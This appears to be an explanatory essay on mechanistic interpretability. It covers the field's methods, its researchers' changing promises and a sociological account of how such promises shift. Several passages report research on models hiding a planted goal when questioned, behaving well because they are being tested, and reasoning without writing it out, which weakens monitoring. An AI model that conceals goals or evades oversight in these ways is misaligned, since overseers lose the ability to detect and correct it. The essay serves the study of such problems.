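# How the promises made for mechanistic interpretability have shifted, and what that predicts

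## What mechanistic interpretability is and why safety researchers wanted it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Since about 2019, leading researchers in the field have said it could make advanced AI safer, and some of them aimed at a full account of how a network computes. Two of the best-known teams, Google DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026, have since announced that they had turned to nearer-term, more practical work.

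Introducing a 2025 interview, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has treated the subject as central since its founding. Chris Olah, who leads the work there, had earlier pursued it at Google and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a team led by Neel Nanda. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did much of the early work on image networks and still does some interpretability research. The start-up Goodfire develops commercial interpretability tools, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce builds open tools for examining AI systems. There are also academic groups at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and other universities. Several of them wrote a survey of the field with company researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

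### Why a network is opaque when every number is visible

Programmers decide each rule in ordinary software, but the makers of a neural network write only the training procedure. This procedure runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Nobody chooses what any single weight is for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

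Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can measure a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any value at any moment. To identify what researchers still don't understand, they use three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and what the quantities in it represent, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. For a neural network, people know essentially everything about the implementation and often very little about the algorithm.

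In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". Anyone with the weights could list every multiplication behind that word and still not know whether the model first identified Texas and then its capital, or had memorised the answer.

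### Why behaviour may not reveal a deceptive model

Engineers usually find out what a system does by testing it. Safety researchers worry that a model might behave well because it is being tested, the case in which testing is weakest. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but shouldn't be relied on.

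A model can give a wrong account of how it reached an answer without intending to deceive. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. If a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately.

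Concealment is the more serious case. Anthropic also describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the biases of the automated graders used in training. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked directly, but interpretability methods found internal signs of it. The experiment is evidence that concealment can leave traces inside a model, but because researchers planted the goal, it provides little evidence about how often models acquire hidden goals on their own. A model may also give a wrong answer either because it lacks the knowledge or because it is withholding it. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used 129 two-choice questions, each with a statement of harmful intent attached, to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the correct answer internally even when it gave the incorrect one.

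Overseers can monitor current models to some degree by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but this may be becoming less effective. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for the UK AI Security Institute which found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These findings strengthen the reasons for wanting to look inside a model, but they don't show that the available tools are adequate.

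### Neurons, features and superposition

The natural place to start is the neuron, one of the network's arithmetic units, which outputs a single number called its activation. This worked fairly well in image networks, where researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and saw that the car neuron used wheel neurons to detect wheels at the bottom of the car. In language models, most neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things.

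Researchers therefore shifted from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "capital city". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction, meaning a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The paper gave the first clear demonstration of this in small artificial networks.

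The arithmetic is easy to follow with three features and two neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use red, green and blue; the same numbers serve for the Dallas example. Give each feature a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- Texas: (1, 0)
- California: (−0.5, 0.87)
- capital: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, their directions add up. Reading a feature back means multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing any negative result with zero. With Texas alone active, the neurons' activities are (1, 0). The read-out for Texas is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For California it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The read-out for capital is also negative and becomes zero.

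| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Read-out: Texas, California, capital |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and capital | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the read-out recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers the right two, but at half strength. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such shrinkage as a drawback of filtering out interference. When three are active, they cancel and the information is lost. The read-out is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the features' strengths, the columns of W are their directions, ReLU replaces negatives with zero, and b is a small correction, here zero.

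Superposition thus helps only when few features are active at once, a condition known as sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Large networks have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such neurons also appear when features do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neurons.

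### What a sparse autoencoder does

The three directions in the toy case are known in advance, but in a real model the researcher has to find them from the activity of the neurons alone. One way to find them is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the two penalties used to train a close relative of the SAE. One is for the squared difference between the original activity and the reconstruction, and the other is for having many features active.

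The toy numbers show why both aims are necessary. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. The activity (1, 0) could therefore mean Texas at strength 1, or Texas at 1.5 with California and capital at 0.5 each. Both combinations reconstruct the activity equally well, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the one with a single feature. Over many texts, the activity of the two neurons will fall mostly along three lines, and an SAE with three units can do well on both aims by lining up one unit with each line. A person or another AI model then reads the passages on which a unit is active and labels the unit, for example as "Texas".

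The method is biased by design towards explanations with few active features. If all three features were active in the proportions just given, the SAE would still show only Texas. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported discouraging results on a separate question, whether SAE features are good enough for practical safety tasks.

### Circuits, probes and steering vectors

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one step of a model's processing. To find the one behind "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside this two-step path, so the model used both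 reasoning and memory.

This finding came from a substitute model, so the researchers then intervened in the real one. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is fairly strong evidence that the intermediate step is real and that the answer depends on it. But the example was chosen from the method's successes. The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of some tens of words took a few hours of human effort to analyze.

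Probes and steering vectors require far fewer resources. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. The researcher picks the concept beforehand, collects examples with and without it, and looks for activity that distinguishes the two. A Texas probe for the toy network could output "Texas" whenever the first neuron exceeds 0.25. It would be right when any one or two features were active but would miss Texas when all three were. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen examples and that they detect correlations, which the model itself may not use. A probe for deception could therefore learn to recognise something that merely accompanied deception in the examples.

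A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In the toy network, "Texas and capital" stands at (0.5, −0.87). Adding (−1.5, 0.87), which is the California direction minus the Texas one, gives (−1, 0), the activity for "California and capital". In Anthropic's best-known demonstration of this kind of intervention, "Golden Gate Claude", researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A use more relevant to safety targets evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

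Researchers continue to develop tools of this kind. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They report that it shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version.

### Three levels of ambition

Researchers have wanted quite different amounts of understanding from these tools, so a result that counts as success for one purpose may be of little use for another.

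Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network fully, which means understanding completely or almost completely how it computes. Lindsey describes this as the historical focus of Anthropic's team. For the Dallas prompt, it would require finding every path to "Austin", including the shortcut and whatever the features leave unexplained, and then doing the same for other prompts. Researchers are far from this goal. Amodei reported that over 30 million features had been found in one mid-sized model, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The goal also depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If the conjecture is false, more effort will not produce a complete understanding.

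Detecting problems reliably requires less explanation and more dependability. A detector could ignore most of a model's workings if it rarely missed a model that lies or seeks power, because a clean result would then be evidence that the model does neither. The Dallas study was not designed to meet this standard, and it does not, because its method gives insight on only a quarter of prompts and cannot certify the rest. To show that a detector meets the standard, testers would need to measure how often it misses problems and raises false alarms on models whose problems they already know.

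The most modest aim is to find useful clues. An investigator who sees "Texas" active has a hypothesis and can check it by swapping in California. A tool that often fails can still be worth having if it helps people solve a problem sooner or better. Most of pragmatic interpretability has this aim. Its practitioners use whatever partial understanding solves a concrete safety problem, and they judge the work by that result. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) adopted this approach for Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They worry most about future systems, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on later ones. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists steering and probing as the typical tools for this work and estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers do it.

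### Hopes, goals, forecasts and commitments

In the broad sense sociologists use, a promise is a public claim that a line of research will or could deliver a stated benefit. Speakers commit more strongly to some of these claims than to others.

A hope describes an outcome the speaker would welcome and thinks possible. It gives no odds and usually no date, so a bad outcome can hardly refute it. A goal is something the speaker is working towards, and missing it reveals little about their judgement if they always considered it a long shot. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. It can be checked, but a single miss is strong evidence against the forecaster only if they were confident. A commitment binds the speaker to do something. A company that said it would release no model that had failed an interpretability check, and then released one, would have broken its word, however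 reasonable its expectations had been. One text can mix several of these, as when Amodei expressed a long-run aspiration to "brain scans" for AI, a goal for 2027 and a bet on the next five to ten years.

The wording of a statement does not always show which kind it is. In an example unrelated to interpretability, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company undertook to build an internal method for finding holes in its safeguards that would match or exceed the combined efforts of its outside bug hunters. The text uses "we will", which sounds like a commitment, but Anthropic listed it as a goal on a roadmap whose goals it may modify, and attached a forecast of "moderate confidence". It also set a target date of January 1, 2027 and planned to judge the result by a report comparing internal with outside findings. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete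 on October 6, 2026.

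## How promises shape a research field

A claim about what a technology will do can bring in money and recruits long before anyone knows whether it is true. Sociologists of expectations study these effects. Their field took shape in Europe in the 1990s as part of science and technology studies, which examines how research and technical change come about. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, laid much of the groundwork by following promises in a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, in the rise of membrane technology and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, credits later work, including Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), with two further ideas. One is that expectations are performative, meaning they help bring about or block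 what they describe. The other is that they are situated, meaning people's confidence depends on their position and when they speak.

These sociologists usually ask what a forecast did at the time, whom it persuaded and who suffered if it failed, rather than whether it was right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as "looking at the future" instead of into it. Their ideas apply most directly when a field scales back, meaning it publicly replaces a goal with one that is narrower, less certain or nearer in time. The sociologists rarely make testable predictions about what should happen next, so readers have to infer these from the mechanisms they describe.

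### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that people turn promises into requirements, so that what a speaker said could be done becomes something researchers have to do. This is the promise-requirement cycle. Suppose a laboratory says that interpretability could one day reveal whether a model is lying. Under van Lente's claim, researchers would then have to find a way to detect lying.

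1. Someone voices the promise. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, notes that it needs a widely acknowledged problem to solve and a credible speaker, and that credibility depends early on support from the specialists closest to the work. The invented promise would fail here if other interpretability researchers said that lying leaves no readable trace, or if few people worried about lying models.

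2. The promise gains attention and money. It has to compete with others, and according to Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, speakers almost have to exaggerate to win allies and investment. Good work can fail at this point. Audétat mentions projects that did produce results, but that sponsors abandoned because the results didn't attract venture capital or because they threatened vested interests.

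3. The promise becomes an agenda. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how people derive specific functions from a picture that is diffuse at first. "Reveal whether a model is lying" might become "detect planted lies in a test model with few false alarms". The danger is that researchers settle on the wrong task and succeed at it without getting any closer to what they promised.

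4. Sponsors, managers and colleagues hold the researchers to the agenda. Audétat says that the eventual result can be far from the original promise, as long as it is convincing enough for another round of funding. The cycle breaks if the result doesn't convince, but also if nobody asks for one. Some fields keep their money and credibility as though they could postpone delivery forever.

5. The researchers work in a protected space, a set of funded activities that their sponsors shield from early judgement. Joly's reason for such shelter is that new options need time to develop and would not survive demands for quick returns. Sponsors may withdraw the protection too soon. They may also keep it up for so long that nobody finds out that a simpler method works better.

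The steps overlap in practice, since the protected space often opens as soon as the money arrives. The cycle also repeats many times. Borup and Konrad say that the gap between promise and activity may shrink with each round, though not always. A claim can therefore become more binding even if its wording stays the same. The laboratory in the example may have only expressed a hope, but once others have hired staff and set milestones because of it, they will treat it as something close to a commitment.

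If van Lente is right, scaling back a promise should start a smaller cycle rather than end the process. The laboratory would replace its promise of a general lie detector with, say, a promise to detect one kind of lie by a certain date, and sponsors would judge it by the new target. Their support should depend mainly on whether they find the new goal convincing, and much less on how far it falls short of the original. The idea would look weak if sponsors cut funding in proportion to the original shortfall, or if they kept funding a new goal that came with no requirement. If a deadline passed and nobody mentioned it, the promise had most likely never become a requirement.

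The cycle also implies that adopting a nearer goal changes a team's protected space. The team's methods should be compared with simpler ones sooner, because sponsors can measure progress toward the nearer goal. A team that announced a turn to practical goals and still went years without such comparisons would be a counterexample.

Some promises are much more exposed to this process than others. Joly distinguishes specific promises from generic ones, which in principle nobody tests for validity. "Understanding AI will make it safer" is a generic promise, while "this method will detect planted lies by next year" is specific. We would therefore expect a field to scale back its specific promises first and keep the generic one. The generic promise is not completely safe, however. Joly points out that the failure of gene therapy led both public authorities and social scientists to reassess biotechnology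 as a whole.

### How an expectation can change what happens

The standard example of a performative expectation is a bank run. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1948 that predicting a bank's collapse can cause it, because depositors who believe the prediction withdraw their money. Joly applies the same reasoning to technology. When a method attracts early users, people gain experience with it, complementary tools are developed and its costs fall, and each of these makes it more attractive to the next user. Alternatives that nobody supports early on become "dead options", even if they might have been better.

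The same could happen with a research method. If most interpretability groups believed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the way forward, they would share code, trained SAEs and a common vocabulary. A new student would have good reason to choose SAEs whatever their merits, and a rival method would start with far less support. The expectation would make SAEs easier to use and more thoroughly studied, but it would not make them able to detect a lie.

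Brown and Michael stress that limit by distinguishing representations of the future from actual events. They note that promises meet obstacles, such as materials that don't behave as hoped and publics that aren't impressed. They also point out that sceptical statements are as performative as hopeful ones. A researcher who says that a new field will disappoint makes it harder for the field to find allies, which helps make the prediction come true.

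Performativity helps explain why people can act on a promise they privately doubt. Brown describes a network of "mutually binding obligations" between innovators, investors, regulators and others. A doubter inside such a network still has a grant to renew and colleagues who depend on the shared plan. Joly adds that people fear being late, since promoters often present a technology as a race with room only for winners. According to Audétat, the bold claims that accompanied the 2001 US nanotechnology programme made many people in European science policy uneasy, but EU decision makers saw no way to react except to fund nanotechnology themselves.

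A research field can appear much more confident in a promise than any of its members would say in private, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose ten researchers each think there is a one-in-ten chance of fully reverse-engineering a large model, and a funder offers grants for trying. All ten apply, which may well be reasonable if success would be valuable enough. The funder sees ten applications and infers that the field is confident, and each applicant infers the same from the other nine, although applying is poor evidence that a researcher expects to succeed.

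When a respected group retreats from such a promise, researchers elsewhere should soon voice doubts, because they have one less reason to keep quiet. Other groups should also change direction after the announcement, not just after the test results that prompted it. If they had already changed when the results came out, or never changed, the announcement had little effect. Timing alone can't settle this, since people who were slow to absorb the results would also change late. Better evidence would be a funder or team that had known the results for months and gave the announcement as its reason for changing.

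### Hype and disappointment

The usual account of a new technology runs from excessive hope to disappointment. In Brown's version, advocates exaggerate to win support, unforeseen problems emerge, and the groups that formed around the promise break up and move to fields where disappointment hasn't yet set in. Borup and Konrad compare the process to a bubble inflating and bursting. They add that expectations may grow again afterwards, with much the same content or in a changed form, and that one area can go through several collapses.

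Brown reports van Lente's explanation of why the fall can be so sudden. Advocates have to keep up their rhetoric even as the problems become more apparent, and perhaps especially then, because growing doubts call for stronger reassurance. Eventually the effort becomes too great, the expectations collapse, and people look for someone to blame. On this account, public confidence is a bad guide to the state of a field, since it may be highest shortly before the collapse.

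It is less clear how general the pattern is. When the researchers building this approach met in Utrecht in June 2003, the programme, Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), listed "Hype-disappointment cycles as a general phenomenon?" as a question for discussion. A year later, Borup and Konrad wrote that the differences between domains were not well understood. Audétat describes a quieter ending as the most common, in which a field loses attention and gets far less money but seldom disappears completely. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine distinguish the "hype cycle" charts that consultancies sell as investment guides from academic work on the influence of expectations.

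Brown and Michael identify a more basic problem, that the account tends to be circular. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then explain the hopes by its youth. To avoid this, we have to judge a technology's stage in some other way, such as by how many people rely on it or how it performs in tests.

The strong version of the account, which includes van Lente's explanation, predicts that researchers will scale back their claims late, after a period of increasingly insistent ones, and that attention, money and staff will then fall quickly. If researchers instead lowered their claims gradually and published their own bad results while funding held steady, that would count against it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team already fits this version poorly, because it reported its own discouraging results on SAEs. The weaker version predicts only that enthusiasm eventually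 declines, and it would be hard to find a field where that doesn't happen.

### How people retell past failures

Brown and Michael distinguish two things people do with old promises: "retrospecting prospects", which is recalling how the future once looked, and "prospecting retrospects", which is using that memory to argue about the future now. The evidence comes from interviews, focus groups and older documents about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Hopes for it had been high around ten years earlier.

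The interviewees largely agreed that the early optimism had been a mistake, but they disagreed about what this meant for stem cells, then a newer source of hope. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation said that putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology. The surgeon saw this problem as specific to xenotransplantation and thought stem cells would not face the same level of obstacles. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to run into the same "brick walls", and blamed the pressure to hype work in order to raise money, which the researcher saw as common to both fields.

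Brown and Michael treat both accounts as performative, in that the surgeon's version helps stem-cell research to find allies and the researcher's hinders it. They also describe a widespread tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened. Their evidence is modest. They call the quoted interviews a "small fieldwork snapshot", and they deliberately invited people to apply the story of promise and disappointment to newer fields, so its frequency in the answers proves little. The contrast between the two explanations is more informative, because it was not determined by the way they framed the question.

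After interpretability researchers scale back a goal, supporters of a new direction should tend to blame a technical flaw that the new direction lacks, while critics should tend to blame a habit of overpromising that it shares. Some people will say they never expected the old goal to be met in full. It would count against this idea if people's explanations were unrelated to what they were now proposing, or if advocates of a new direction regularly warned that their own work might fail in the same way.

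A convenient explanation can still be correct. Pig kidneys do provoke the human immune system, and a research method can have a flaw that its successor doesn't. Readers can check such an explanation by comparing what people now say about an old promise with what they wrote when they made it. Claims of private doubt also need a dated record, because someone who says after a retreat from a promise that they had always been sceptical may have kept that doubt quiet or may be adjusting their memory.

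### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), who had earlier studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce the knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the people closest to that work, falls at some distance from it, and rises again farther away. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people who know a technology best trust it most.

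The makers are at the near end. They have seen experiments fail and know which results depended on judgement or luck, so they are cautious. Committed users and promoters are in the dip. They rely on the technology or speak for it, but they get the finished result without seeing the difficulties behind it. Outsiders are at the far end, and include people who favour a rival technology or who object on moral, economic or political grounds. In interpretability, the makers are the researchers who build and test the tools. An executive or funder who cites those tools as grounds for confidence is in the dip, while a researcher committed to another approach to safety is an outsider.

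Brown and Michael revise this picture in two ways. First, they address the fact that scientists often make confident claims about their own work, which seems to contradict it. They argue that the same scientist can have doubts as a researcher but speak with certainty as an entrepreneur using the research to attract investment. Second, they describe how the trough changes over time. It narrowed as the difficulties with xenotransplantation became widely known and fewer people remained confident.

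Both changes are plausible, but with the one about scientists' double role, no statement could contradict the theory if analysts class any scientist who sounds doubtful as a researcher and any who sounds sure as an entrepreneur. They can avoid this by classifying the setting before reading what the scientist said. For example, they would class a scientist as a researcher in the limitations section of a technical paper and as an entrepreneur in a fundraising pitch.

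Under that rule, the trough implies an order of events. Doubts should appear in the makers' technical writing well before anyone scales back the public goal. Promoters should revise their views last and most, and outsiders should hardly need to revise theirs. If a fault surprised the makers after users or outsiders had already identified it, that would be evidence against this order.

Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. Producers and users were also hard to tell apart, partly because people at several sites produced the models. Large AI companies may also blur this distinction, since one company can build an interpretability tool, apply it to its own product and advertise the result. The certainty trough is therefore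 more useful as a first guess about who will have doubts than as a rule about whose doubts are correct.

### Can the theory be wrong?

The most serious objection to the sociology of expectations is that it seems able to explain any outcome afterwards. If a promise attracts money and the technology works, sociologists can call the expectation performative, and if the technology fails, they can say the materials resisted. They can explain sponsors leaving by saying the researchers did not meet the requirement, and sponsors staying by saying the protected space held. Audétat concedes that the framework "does not always work", citing promises that lose support after delivering or keep it after failing. He proposes adding another factor, a promise's popularity in the media and the wider culture. He may well be right, but each added factor also makes it easier to fit awkward cases into the framework.

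One reply is that the sociologists never set out to forecast. Brown and Michael say that an earlier collection, *Contested Futures*, entirely avoided predicting what would become of the innovations it studied. An account of how something happened can be valuable without predicting the next case, as much historical writing is. This is a fair defence of the original research, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the theory to predict what a field will do.

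The better reply is that the separate mechanisms rule out more than the theory as a whole does. Each implies something about who changes their mind first, what they say and where the money goes. An analyst can write these implications down in advance, along with the sponsor, the requirement and the date, and then check them against events. Brown and Michael seem to accept this kind of test. They end by saying that their own model is subject to the processes they describe, and that it remains to be seen whether its prospects will be worth looking back on.

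Such a test also needs a rival explanation, and the obvious one is ordinary learning, in which researchers try a method, find that it works less well than they had hoped and move to something else. If that is what happened, changes of direction should closely follow test results, makers and promoters who see the same results should revise their views at about the same time, and later accounts of the old goal should match the documents in which people first stated it. The sociology is needed only where the record departs from this pattern, for instance where funding follows an announcement instead of the evidence behind it. Amodei's goal for 2027 is a convenient case because he stated it publicly, with a date, in 2025, so nobody has to rely on memory for what it was.

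## What interpretability researchers promised from 2019 to 2024

On November 1, 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the first detailed account of Olah's ideas about how interpretability could make advanced AI safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the things people can do.) Hubinger wrote the post after many exchanges with Olah, who then led the Clarity team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that it was only an interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views, so it is reasonable to treat its claims as Olah's.

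### Auditing comes first

Hubinger listed four possible benefits in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing. Developers would inspect a model's internals before releasing it. If it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and train another. Hubinger called this a "mulligan", the golfer's word for a second try at a bad shot.
2. Deliberate design. Engineers would understand why their models worked and rely less on trial and error.
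3. Feedback on process. Trainers would reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, at the risk of teaching it to look good to their tools.
4. Microscope AI. People would train a model to make predictions, never let it act, and learn about the world by reading what it had worked out.

Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with AI agents and was betting mainly on the other three.

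All four assume that very strong interpretability is possible, a belief Olah knew many safety researchers didn't share. He imagined translating a network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on the Clarity team, explained in the comments that a faithful version could replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. Olah also guessed that networks would become easier to understand as they approached human ability, because better image networks seemed to have crisper concepts, but that beyond that point their concepts would become alien to us.

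Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence for this guess weak. Nobody knew how the networks constructed these apparently human concepts, and he didn't expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale. He also pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong Go programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

### From image networks to a list of 19 arguments

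*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early paper in the field, made no explicit promise about AI safety. It proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits arise in different networks. It called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

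*Zoom In* had its strongest evidence for small parts of one image network. Once the researchers understood the network's curve detectors, they could set the weights by hand and get detectors that behaved much like the originals. They had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks, and said they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Hubinger nevertheless recommended the paper to safety researchers in a post, as a set of testable claims on which they might be able to build a field.

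In 2021, after moving to Anthropic, Olah made the safety case himself in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. At best, he said, people would understand everything inside a very powerful AI system and could be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. If that was too hard, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative. If that also failed, they would catch problems "with some probability" and get another try. The chance to try again had headed the 2019 list and was now the fallback, though Olah still aspired to catch every problem.

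Scale scared Olah most. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. Olah had some reasons for hope. For example, his colleagues could simplify a curve-detecting circuit 50-fold after noticing that it repeated the same pattern at different angles. But even if every circuit could be simplified that much, a gap of roughly 100,000-fold would remain.

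Olah put his optimism at perhaps "greater than 50%" and added that he was probably slightly deluded. He wanted the AI safety field to pursue several agendas so that it didn't depend on his. When asked whether interpretability had made any system more reliable, he said it had revealed some things worth worrying about, but he didn't know of a case where this had led to a fix.

Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments already in circulation for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). They ranged from auditing to helping regulators and building trust between rival developers. He described the list as scattered, early-stage thoughts and later said it had taken one to three hours to write. In quick ratings by a small discussion group, helping other safety research came first, detecting deception second, auditing a finished model third and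 microscope AI seventeenth.

Nanda thought that detecting deception might require much less than a full audit, because researchers might only need to find a few relevant features or circuits. This was a change from the 2019 post, where Hubinger had said auditing could help a lot as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Nanda reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a very skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them.

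Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that auditing would achieve much even if it worked. He argued in the comments on Nanda's list that if one laboratory found its model dangerous and held it back, a less careful one might release something similar. Shah preferred to use interpretability tools during training, to keep deception from developing, but Nanda expected that this would train the model to defeat the tools. A year later, Shah wrote that he had understated the value of auditing, since laboratories might race less if they knew their rivals checked their models thoroughly.

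### Company plans, papers and publicity

In 2023 interpretability became part of company strategy. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) considered several scenarios that differed in how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. For "medium-hard" ones, Anthropic called success at mechanistic interpretability "our best bet". It hoped to examine models much as programmers review code, and either find unsafe parts or provide strong guarantees of safety. But it didn't commit to achieving this, and wrote that it couldn't guarantee its research would succeed and that it had little attachment to its current plans.

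Olah (2023) was more tentative in *Interpretability Dreams*. He presented the essay as an informal note on aspirations, most of which depended on solving superposition first. In its abstract for the essay, Anthropic acknowledged that its path to scaling interpretability "has often been obscure".

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that they aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do safety research, and to search its internals automatically for signs of trouble. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike and Sutskever wrote that success wasn't guaranteed. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year after the announcement.

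Technical papers were usually more cautious than the publicity around them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and left open whether the method would work on the largest models. Anthropic's announcement drew a strong conclusion from such a small model, saying that the company now saw engineering rather than science as the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models.

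The gap was smaller the following May, when Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with paying users, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They found millions of features, including some related to deception and dangerous content. They cautioned against inferring much from the presence of these features, because a model needs some concept of lying even to understand a story about a liar. This time Anthropic's announcement included a major caveat: finding all of the model's features with current techniques would take far more computation than training the model had taken. *Wired* reported in its headline that Anthropic had figured out a way to look inside the black box.

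This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough only loosely. The more confident statements did come from people promoting the work, but researchers often help write their company's announcements, so how confident they sound may depend more on the occasion than on who they are.

### The claims side by side

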